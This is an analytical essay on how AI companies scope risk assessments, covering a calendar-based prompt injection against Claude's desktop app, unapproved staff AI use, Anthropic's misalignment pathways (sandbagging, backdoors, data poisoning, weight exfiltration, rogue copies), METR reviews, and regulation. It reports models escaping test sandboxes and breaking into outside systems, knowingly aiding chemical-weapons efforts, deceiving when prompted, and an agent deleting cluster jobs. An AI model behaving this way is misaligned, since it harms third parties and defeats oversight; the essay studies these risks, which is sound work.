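Anthropic applied this reasoning to individual users in February 2026. The security company LayerX had reported that a calendar entry could make Claude's desktop application run code on a user's computer if the user had installed certain extensions and asked Claude to deal with new events. Anthropic declined to fix this, considering the attack outside its threat model because users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do.

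Such a user has chosen to connect a calendar and to install a tool that can run code. Each choice is fairly harmless alone, and neither gives the user reason to suspect that a stranger's invitation can now reach the tool through the calendar. A user who doesn't know this has not meaningfully accepted the risk. VentureBeat reported that Willison objects to asking ordinary users to spot injections. Users often cannot see the hidden text, and the data may already have leaked by the time an agent does something visibly odd.

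Asking the user for approval gives limited protection. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. In the simulated workplaces, this policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%. GPT-6 Astra's leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, although its unauthorised purchases fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. One possible explanation is that an agent doesn't ask about an action it doesn't recognise as a leak. These tests measured mistakes more than planted attacks, but in both cases the user can refuse only what the agent shows him.

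The defence therefore holds for a business with security staff, if its supplier has told it in writing which attacks the model does not resist. It is weak for an individual, whose only real choice may be whether to use the product. It is weaker still for the people who wrote the emails in the mailbox, who did not choose the assistant and may not know it exists. A developer that sells directly to the public could make up for much of this by making narrow permissions the default, so that a user must deliberately choose to give the assistant both private data and a way to send it out. Microsoft goes further and advises rethinking a feature that a company cannot defend without unacceptable harm to the people affected.

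### Staff who use tools that nobody approved

A business can set permissions only for tools it knows about. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the operators described staff using AI tools without approval, and some estimated that 80 or 90% of people did so. The remaining operator had blocked unapproved tools early on.

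Most of this use was mundane, such as drafting reports, summarising regulations and getting help with code. But staff had also put engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions into public chatbots. One operator reported more than 1,300 alerts from its data-leak monitoring in a single month, and another had a privacy breach when someone shared code containing personal information. Interviewees reported no major incidents or malicious intent. They also knew of no unapproved agents, only people chatting with a model.

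Buying an approved tool reduced the problem but did not end it, because staff kept using public chatbots they found more capable or easier to reach. Vendors also added AI features to products that an operator had already assessed, sometimes with little notice, so an employee could follow every rule and still use AI that nobody had examined. One interviewee described how AI analysis could reveal a colleague's pay even when every access control worked as designed.

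Here the employee makes the decision, but much of the risk falls on the operator and on the customers whose data or water supply may depend on it. The operator could block everything, as the one exception did, but many interviewees thought this would push staff to use their own phones, where the employer could see nothing. Most operators instead combined monitoring and training with an approved alternative. This seems sensible, although the training rarely mentioned unapproved tools. Interviewees often tolerated the use of these tools because it had not led to serious harm, and people had reasoned the same way about the Nimrod.

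The interviewees were senior people describing their own organisations, so they may have missed much of what staff do. This matters most for the finding about agents, because an employee could run one from a personal laptop. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues state that their threat model leaves out autonomous agents and assumes that staff are curious or in a hurry, not hostile. Both limits fit what the interviewees had seen by April. But an employee who connected an unapproved agent to a work mailbox would again combine private mail, web pages and a way to send data out, and the firm would have no chance to write a list of approved sites.

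## Misalignment assessments that leave out misuse and mistakes

A misalignment assessment is an argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own, because the model lacks the inclination or the ability, or because the company's safeguards would stop it. It does not cover dangers that people bring to the model, such as prompt injections and unapproved tools. Anthropic published a pilot assessment in October 2025 and has since changed the scope more than once.

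### From sabotage to misalignment

In its pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible. It excluded threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role", as well as milder kinds of misalignment, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and test-hardcoding (writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem).

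Part of the argument was that Opus 4 was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan in secret. It often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It sometimes got simple sums wrong, and it had tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. This unreliability is fair evidence against elaborate sabotage, but an assessment that also covered accidents would have had to count it as a source of risk, because a model that invents account numbers can do damage accidentally.

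Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 excludes harm that people cause intentionally in its second sentence, but it appears to bring accidents into scope. Its definition of sabotage includes altering safety research "inadvertently", and it names innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as one possible cause of catastrophe. Of the four main claims in its argument, three are about whether the model has dangerous goals, and the fourth is about its limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans. None directly addresses ordinary error, such as a model with no hidden agenda deleting the wrong files, so the definition is broader than the evidence.

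Anthropic also narrowed the scope of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April. Three days later, the company clarified that some paragraphs concerned only risks from failures similar to those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

The company-wide risk report of February 2026 had also called this threat "Sabotage". In August Anthropic renamed it "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and dropped the word "inadvertently" from its description. Mowshowitz points out that the August version explicitly excludes sloppy code and "honest mistakes". That version defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. Possible objections include that the computation is unethical, illegal or contrary to Claude's constitution,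 the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

The new definition is clearer than the February one and matches the evidence better. It also means that August's "low" rating does not cover a kind of harm that the old definition at least mentioned.

### The argument of August 2026

The report describes the position on 15 July 2026 and concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could bring about serious harm:

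1. It holds back effort across much of the company's safety research, which researchers call sandbagging.
2. It undermines a particular piece of safety research.
3. It plants backdoors in code to help later misaligned models.
4. It poisons the data used to train later models.
5. It copies its own weights out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.
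7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into five parts:

Total risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent + unlisted pathways + engineered

The first three parts cover harm that misalignment nobody created on purpose could cause through the eight pathways. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Each part is the product of three things: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic mostly judges these in words such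 as "low" and "somewhat likely" rather than in numbers.

Eight claims give the details of the argument. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because if a model could easily hide its misbehaviour, Anthropic's having seen little serious misbehaviour would be weaker evidence.

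Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, could reflect only what Anthropic had examined when it published the report on 14 August. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders in the AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October.

Claims 3 and 4 deal with misalignment that Anthropic has not found. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because earlier Claude models showed no sign of it. It considers the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment low, but is less confident about this. Claims 5 and 6 deal with safeguards. Anthropic thinks the safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but finds it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent one from unknown,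 pervasive misalignment.

Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the risk from unlisted pathways is low. Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment deliberately engineered by a person or another AI is also low.

Anthropic thought these arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low". The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

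### What depends on the list being complete

Claims 2 to 6 give the likelihood that the eight pathways lead to catastrophe. A ninth pathway, however dangerous, could affect the total only through claim 7. If claim 7 were mistaken, the conclusion would be wrong even if all the other arguments held.

Suppose each of the eight listed pathways has a 0.01% chance of leading to a catastrophe in a year. Their combined chance is about 0.08%. If an unlisted pathway has a 0.1% chance, the true total is about 0.18%, more than twice the total for the eight listed pathways.

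Anthropic's support for claim 7 is thin by comparison. Its argument is essentially that it thought carefully about how misalignment could turn into catastrophe, arrived at these eight pathways, and has a case that each is unlikely or manageable. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic uses claim 7 again to justify considering mainly pathways 5 and 6 for harm that the company could not reverse.

The list has also changed surprisingly little. The pilot had nine pathways. In August 2026, Anthropic kept eight of them, slightly reworded, and dropped "leaks that sabotage the AI developer". In the pilot, it had called leaks the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest from direct catastrophic harm, and that distance is a decent reason to drop it. Anthropic added no pathways in those ten months, even though they included the break-in at Hugging Face and several escapes from test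 environments. Perhaps the original list was very good, or perhaps people who have a list tend to sort new events into it.

Mowshowitz rejects claim 7 for a related reason. He considers the list useful and necessary, but he doesn't think that ruling out eight dangers rules out all others. He argues that Anthropic had thought about how to handle these eight, so its success with them is poor evidence about a danger it has not prepared for. He compares this to machine learning, where researchers judge a model on a "held-out test set" of examples not used in its training. He also thinks some of the pathways require almost cartoonish villainy compared with what actually happened at OpenAI.

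The list affects monitoring as well as the calculation. Anthropic's automated monitors check transcripts for contributions to any of the eight pathways. They also check for broader signs, such as deception and serious violations of the user's wishes, so they might well catch an unlisted danger. Mowshowitz would add a category for anything odd that the monitor cannot explain.

No analyst can prove that a list of dangers is complete, and the uncertainty margin Anthropic added to its rating presumably helps allow for omissions. But the company could test claim 7 more directly than it has, for instance by asking people who have not seen the list to write their own, or by checking whether each real incident fits a pathway.

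### A person who steers a willing model

Misuse and misalignment are easiest to separate when a malicious person uses an obedient model or a misaligned model deceives a well-meaning person, but many realistic cases involve both.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were unusually open to misuse in tests where they operated a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the models had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts toward chemical weapons. In some tests, Opus 4.6 was also more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when a person's prompt told it to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly.

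Another part of the risk report covers the chemical weapons risks that the misalignment assessment leaves out. It is less clear which assessment should cover an executive who tells an agent to win a contract at any cost, if the agent then carries out a campaign of bribery and forgery. People who study misuse may assume the model will refuse, while people who study misalignment may assume nobody will push it to misbehave. Each assumption is reasonable within its own assessment, but both are false in this case.

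Anthropic does track misuse elsewhere. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes six months of disrupting cyber operations by suspected state groups, criminals and political activists, and tries to measure how much Claude helped them. This record is valuable, but describing the cases the company caught is different from estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Claim 8 covers one kind of human involvement, the deliberate engineering of misalignment. Anthropic argues that this would be hard to do unnoticed and that few people would want the resulting catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that a deliberate flaw could have unintended consequences. Someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose, perhaps to favour a product, and cause much more harm than they meant to.

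### An agent that is merely careless

The August report gives an example of carelessness in a chapter on failures of Anthropic's safety processes. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, those agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. One then deleted several other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident, which alerted staff, who shut it down.

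This agent had more freedom than most saboteurs would have, and staff caught it because it was clumsy. But an accidental deletion doesn't count as misalignment under the August definition, so it adds nothing to the calculated risk. The chapter reports that such accidents happen but doesn't estimate how likely a worse one is.

An AI could also produce a misaligned system without being misaligned itself, by being sloppy when it starts other agents or trains a new model. Mowshowitz credits this point to the researcher Nate Soares. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's 2026 incidents involved more incidental harm, including accidental damage to the training process, than intentional harm. An accidentally corrupted training run might do as much harm as a deliberately poisoned one.

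After an incident, the company also has to decide whether to classify it as misalignment. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its test incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that includes this letter and notes that Anthropic later backed away from it. If the letter's explanation had stood, the incidents would have counted as engineering faults and given an analyst little evidence about misalignment. Anthropic later found recklessness in its models, which puts at least part of the incidents back within the scope of a misalignment assessment.

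### Cyberattacks that fall short of catastrophe

Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models, partly because it does not consider them catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz understands the argument but thinks that in practice the company has to deal with them.

Anthropic does measure hacking ability, and says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released. The assessment also covers some of the danger from hacking, because hacking is a likely step in several of the eight pathways, such as copying the weights out of the company.

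A model that breaks into an ordinary business and stops there fits none of the eight pathways. Pathways 1 to 6 concern the model's own developer or the model's escape, and pathways 7 and 8 concern AI developers and governments. Yet break-ins of roughly this kind led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating. The company evidently thought they revealed something about its models that mattered for catastrophe, although its argument was not structured to include them. Raising the rating was a sensible use of judgement, and it is also evidence against claim 7.

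The case for leaving out the direct harm is stronger. A stolen customer database is a matter for the police and the courts, and a report on catastrophes cannot cover every crime. This reasoning holds as long as the harms are separate. If thousands of copies of one model share the same fault, many moderate break-ins could happen in the same week, and an analyst who dismissed each one individually would miss their combined harm.

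### METR's reviews

Anthropic has had METR review several of these documents. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this was unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

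In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear but saw problems with its rigour. Its main disagreement was about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR had access to passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to about two dozen questions. It also reviewed a revised version of the report that Anthropic prepared.

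METR's sharpest criticism that spring concerned a neighbouring topic, the risk that AI automates research and development. In its February report, Anthropic had called this risk very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". One objection was that the scope was too narrow. Anthropic had argued that its models could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree well before then. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

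By August, Anthropic was using the pace of progress as its early warning, with the threshold set at twice the pace before AI began to help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to internal data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. The February argument used a narrower definition that could not have covered this danger.

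In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument itself. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

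So METR accepted the rating on much narrower grounds than Anthropic had offered. The difference matters because a somewhat stronger model might keep its predecessor's good safeguards but would no longer be as weak. METR's agreement also provides little evidence about mistakes, since a weak model can make plenty of them.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

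### What METR leaves out

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concentrates on rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. It leaves out indirect undermining of human control, which an AI could do without running any unauthorised copies, for example by skewing safety research or by giving officials advice that serves some other goal.

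A rogue deployment is a fairly definite event. An investigator can ask whether an agent could get the computing power, hide the activity and keep it going, and can look for traces in the logs. Slightly bad advice looks much like ordinary work, and there is no settled way to measure how much it weakens control. These are practical reasons to start with rogue deployments, but they aren't evidence that indirect undermining is less dangerous. Anthropic's pathways 1, 2 and 8 address some of the same issues, so each set of reports partly makes up for what the other leaves out.

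Carelessness also counts for little in METR's scheme. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) grades incidents by how deceptive an agent was and how far it "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. The agent that deleted other jobs by accident would score near zero on both scales. METR also considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of single models. Company-wide assessments would help with internal models that never get a system card, but they can still leave out the same kinds of harm.

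### Narrow assessments and "Risks Not Considered"

There is a good case for assessing misalignment separately, because misuse, mistakes and misalignment call for different evidence. Evidence about misuse concerns people's motives and what they could do without AI. Evidence about mistakes concerns reliability, and evidence about misalignment concerns what a model tends to do when it could get away with misbehaving. A report that mixed all three might support none of its conclusions well. Mowshowitz would like the August report to cover risks from future models, but mostly accepts their omission because the report already runs to 186 pages.

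Narrow claims are also easier to dispute. METR could accept Anthropic's rating but reject the grounds for it because the company had listed them one by one. The ability to dispute claims this way is worth protecting because the field has few agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify. A single estimate covering every kind of harm would probably make verification harder, because more of it would rest on judgement that outsiders could not check.

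Even together, the assessments leave out some risks. A reader who sees "low" for misalignment and "low" for weapons may conclude that the company's models are low-risk, although neither rating covers the careless agent or the executive's forged documents.

A short section headed "Risks Not Considered", placed beside the overall rating, would be an easy remedy. The August report already has a passage on considerations outside its scope, but it comes near the end of the misalignment chapter, after the limitations. The new section would list each omitted risk with the reason for omitting it, where the company assesses it, if anywhere, and its approximate size. The entry for carelessness might read: "We count only misaligned actions. We describe past accidents in chapter 5 and have not estimated the chance of a serious one."

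An entry like this would take an afternoon to write, and a company would be uncomfortable printing "have not estimated", which may prompt someone to make the estimate. Lawyers might turn the section into a long list of every conceivable harm, as they have with the risk factors in company prospectuses, but a one-page limit would help. The section could only list omissions the company knows about, so in February 2026 it would not have mentioned the contractors whose conversations ran without filters.

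## Who checks what a company leaves out

A company that adds a "Risks Not Considered" section to its reports still chooses what goes into it. How far outsiders can dispute that choice depends on what they can see. Graders read only what the company publishes, while regulators can demand documents and auditors may see internal files. Courts usually get involved after someone has been harmed and seeks compensation.

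### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frontier safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They adapted 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a framework that does not mention the subject, to 100%, for one whose treatment is exemplary. The overall score gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 grades, so a company can dispute any of them.

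| Company | Overall | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% |

Anthropic leads mainly because it scored 49% on governance. OpenAI did better at identifying risks, the area that covers what companies leave out. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework.

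One criterion is whether a company justifies leaving out a kind of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it. The grading was strict. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, scored 10% or less even though its framework openly rejects radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, on the grounds that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

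Cohere stated the exclusion and gave a reason, which is more than most companies did, but it still scored no more than 10%. The low score seems fair because the reason is weak. Immature studies leave the size of a risk unknown, and Cohere treated that uncertainty as grounds for ignoring the risk. Test results showing that its models are bad at the relevant tasks would have been a much better reason.

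OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for the risks they track, such as being severe and measurable, but they don't explain which criterion each excluded risk fails. Requiring a risk to be measurable is questionable, since it excludes any risk that nobody has learned to measure, however large. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet on its list.

One objection is that this method rewards good writing over safety, and Stelling and colleagues accept much of it. They grade whether a commitment is there, so a company can score well with a danger threshold set far too high. A company can also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. The Anthropic framework they graded, version 2.2, was in force for most of the eleven months when contractors used Claude without weapons filters, but nobody could have marked it down for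 that just by reading it.

The scores are therefore more useful for judging how easily an outsider could hold a company to its commitments, as Habryka tried to do with Anthropic, than for ranking companies by safety, which they do poorly.

### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those of large-scale harm. A developer can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety chapter. Developers must address certain risks. The Commission's list includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

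A signatory must also list other risks its model could pose, taking into account serious incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer whose models had never escaped would still have had to consider an escape. This requirement is close to what all twelve frameworks lacked, but the Code lets the company judge which of the listed risks are systemic.

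The Code is more specific about insiders than Anthropic's current policy. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, signatories must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the parameters of unreleased models or the systems that manage them. They must also train staff to recognise insider threats, use sandboxes to make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, and check training data for tampering.

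The background checks would not have covered nearly all of Anthropic's 50,000 feedback workers, who could talk to the models but had no access to the weights. It is also unclear whether a technician at a cloud company counts as a contractor. Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about much the same question.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

American state laws define their scope partly by the size of the disaster. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control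 of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They later amended it to follow California's law more closely. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Illinois law lists both development and deployment as triggers for regulation, although the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

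California's definition covers the danger from unfiltered contractors, because its list includes help with a biological weapon. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, since that attack killed nobody and presumably cost far less than $1 billion. Under the definition, the attack matters mainly as a warning of something worse. A thousand separate break-ins costing $5 million each would do $5 billion in damage without any of them reaching the threshold. An agent that destroyed a hospital's records by mistake might not count either, however many patients died, if it had committed no crime and had not evaded anyone's control. The definition also leaves out discrimination and loss of privacy.

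Other laws cover ordinary break-ins, but leaving out the hospital is harder to defend, because the harm could be just as large and only the cause differs.

California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) contrasts this with the European law, which doesn't explicitly mention them. But Stelling and colleagues report that under SB 53 a company can pay up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer wide exclusions and vague wording, because a framework that promises less is harder to violate.

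### The research exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act itself excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests, so the companies could argue that the act did not apply. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report in which Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, said the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

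MLex (2026) points out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That could be read to include a test that reaches real systems by accident, though the drafters presumably meant tests run there on purpose. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the law applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

A different argument relies on internal use. Pistillo reads the act to mean that a general-purpose model counts as being on the market when a company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, even if the company never sells the model. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count. But Pistillo also thinks testing before such use is probably exempt, and a hacking test on a research model seems to fit that description better. The argument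 would be stronger if staff were already using the model for other work.

The Commission also told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties apply from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. This does not settle whether a model that stays inside the company is covered at all, which Pistillo treats as a separate question from what duties a covered model carries before its release. The attack on Hugging Face involved both an internal research model and the released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the exemption might protect OpenAI for one model and not the other.

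A research exemption makes sense because scientists need to study dangerous models, and a model that stays in its sandbox harms nobody outside. The exemption therefore depends on the same assumption as the tests, that the model will stay contained, and it stops making sense once a model gets out. The Commission official's position is therefore sensible policy, whether or not the act's text supports it. But a regulator that can act only after an escape cannot inspect the sandbox beforehand, when an inspection would do the most good. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

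### Where the EU inquiries stand

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It first sent questions to more than 30 AI companies. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing such a request, or giving misleading answers, is itself grounds for a fine.

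As of 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it has not found that either company broke the law. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission took that view, a company could be at fault for leaving an escape out of its threat model, as well as for the escape itself.

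The inquiries also depend on companies reporting what happened. Soares writes that the act required OpenAI to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry, and that the Commission has acknowledged that the report is missing. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. Herbosch is one of 60 outside experts on the panel that advises the office, which held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

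### Who pays when an outsider is harmed

A fine would not compensate the organisations that the models attacked. Companies usually settle by contract who pays for an accident, including one involving AI. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, advises businesses to check whether their contracts with AI developers, evaluators and sandbox providers require these suppliers to tell them about an incident that starts in the supplier's environment and reaches theirs. The firm notes that in the summer's incidents, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and looked at it only after something else prompted a search.

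This is good advice for customers, but third parties have no contract to check. The security company that ran Claude's malicious package had no agreement with Anthropic or Irregular about the test and could not have known that it needed one.

Even a customer may recover little, because software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If the 200-person firm had bought its email assistant for $40,000 a year on such terms and a leak cost it $500,000, the vendor would owe at most $40,000 and the firm would bear the other $460,000.

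The firm's insurer may not pay. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, that exclude generative AI from a business's general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. An insurer at least has to put such an exclusion in the policy, so the firm can read it and perhaps buy separate cover. If the firm has no separate cover and cannot pay, the loss falls on the customers whose contracts leaked.

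Someone without a contract can sue, but the law on escaped models is unsettled. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Soares quotes the researcher Gianmarco Gori on Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it. The directive would not have helped this summer's victims, because it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and most of the known victims were organisations.

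The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would address the stranger's position more directly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would shift the cost of harm from victims to developers, giving developers a financial reason to consider people outside their threat models. Victims would still have to find out who had attacked them, and some past victims learned of the attacks only because Anthropic told them. The draft has one Republican backer and is a long way from becoming law.

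### What auditors see and the public does not

Auditors and regulators can see things that a lawsuit might take years to uncover. Under the EU's Code, a signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts to test one.

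The public gets less, because SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is right, because a precise account of how a monitor fails would help someone get past it.

Readers cannot assume that redacted passages would leave a report's conclusions unchanged. The examples withheld from Anthropic's August risk report lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring, and readers could not have inferred this from the published pages alone. An auditor can reduce this problem without revealing secrets by saying whether the redacted material strengthens or weakens the conclusion, as METR in effect did.

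Outside review is not guaranteed either. The Code requires independent evaluators to test a model, but the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption depends partly on similar benchmark results, which would not reveal that a company had changed its contractors' settings or its package server.

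Regulators may also lack the people to use their powers. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had led its drafting said the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff. They also said nobody there was responsible for following developments in frontier AI and considering what they meant for the office. Their statement is reproduced with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

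Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. What the audits catch will depend largely on what auditors are free to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will also leave out whatever the framework excludes. Such an auditor could have passed Anthropic's exemption process in 2025 by confirming that staff had vetted every user on the list. The auditor would have needed a count of all traffic that bypassed the filters to find the contractors.
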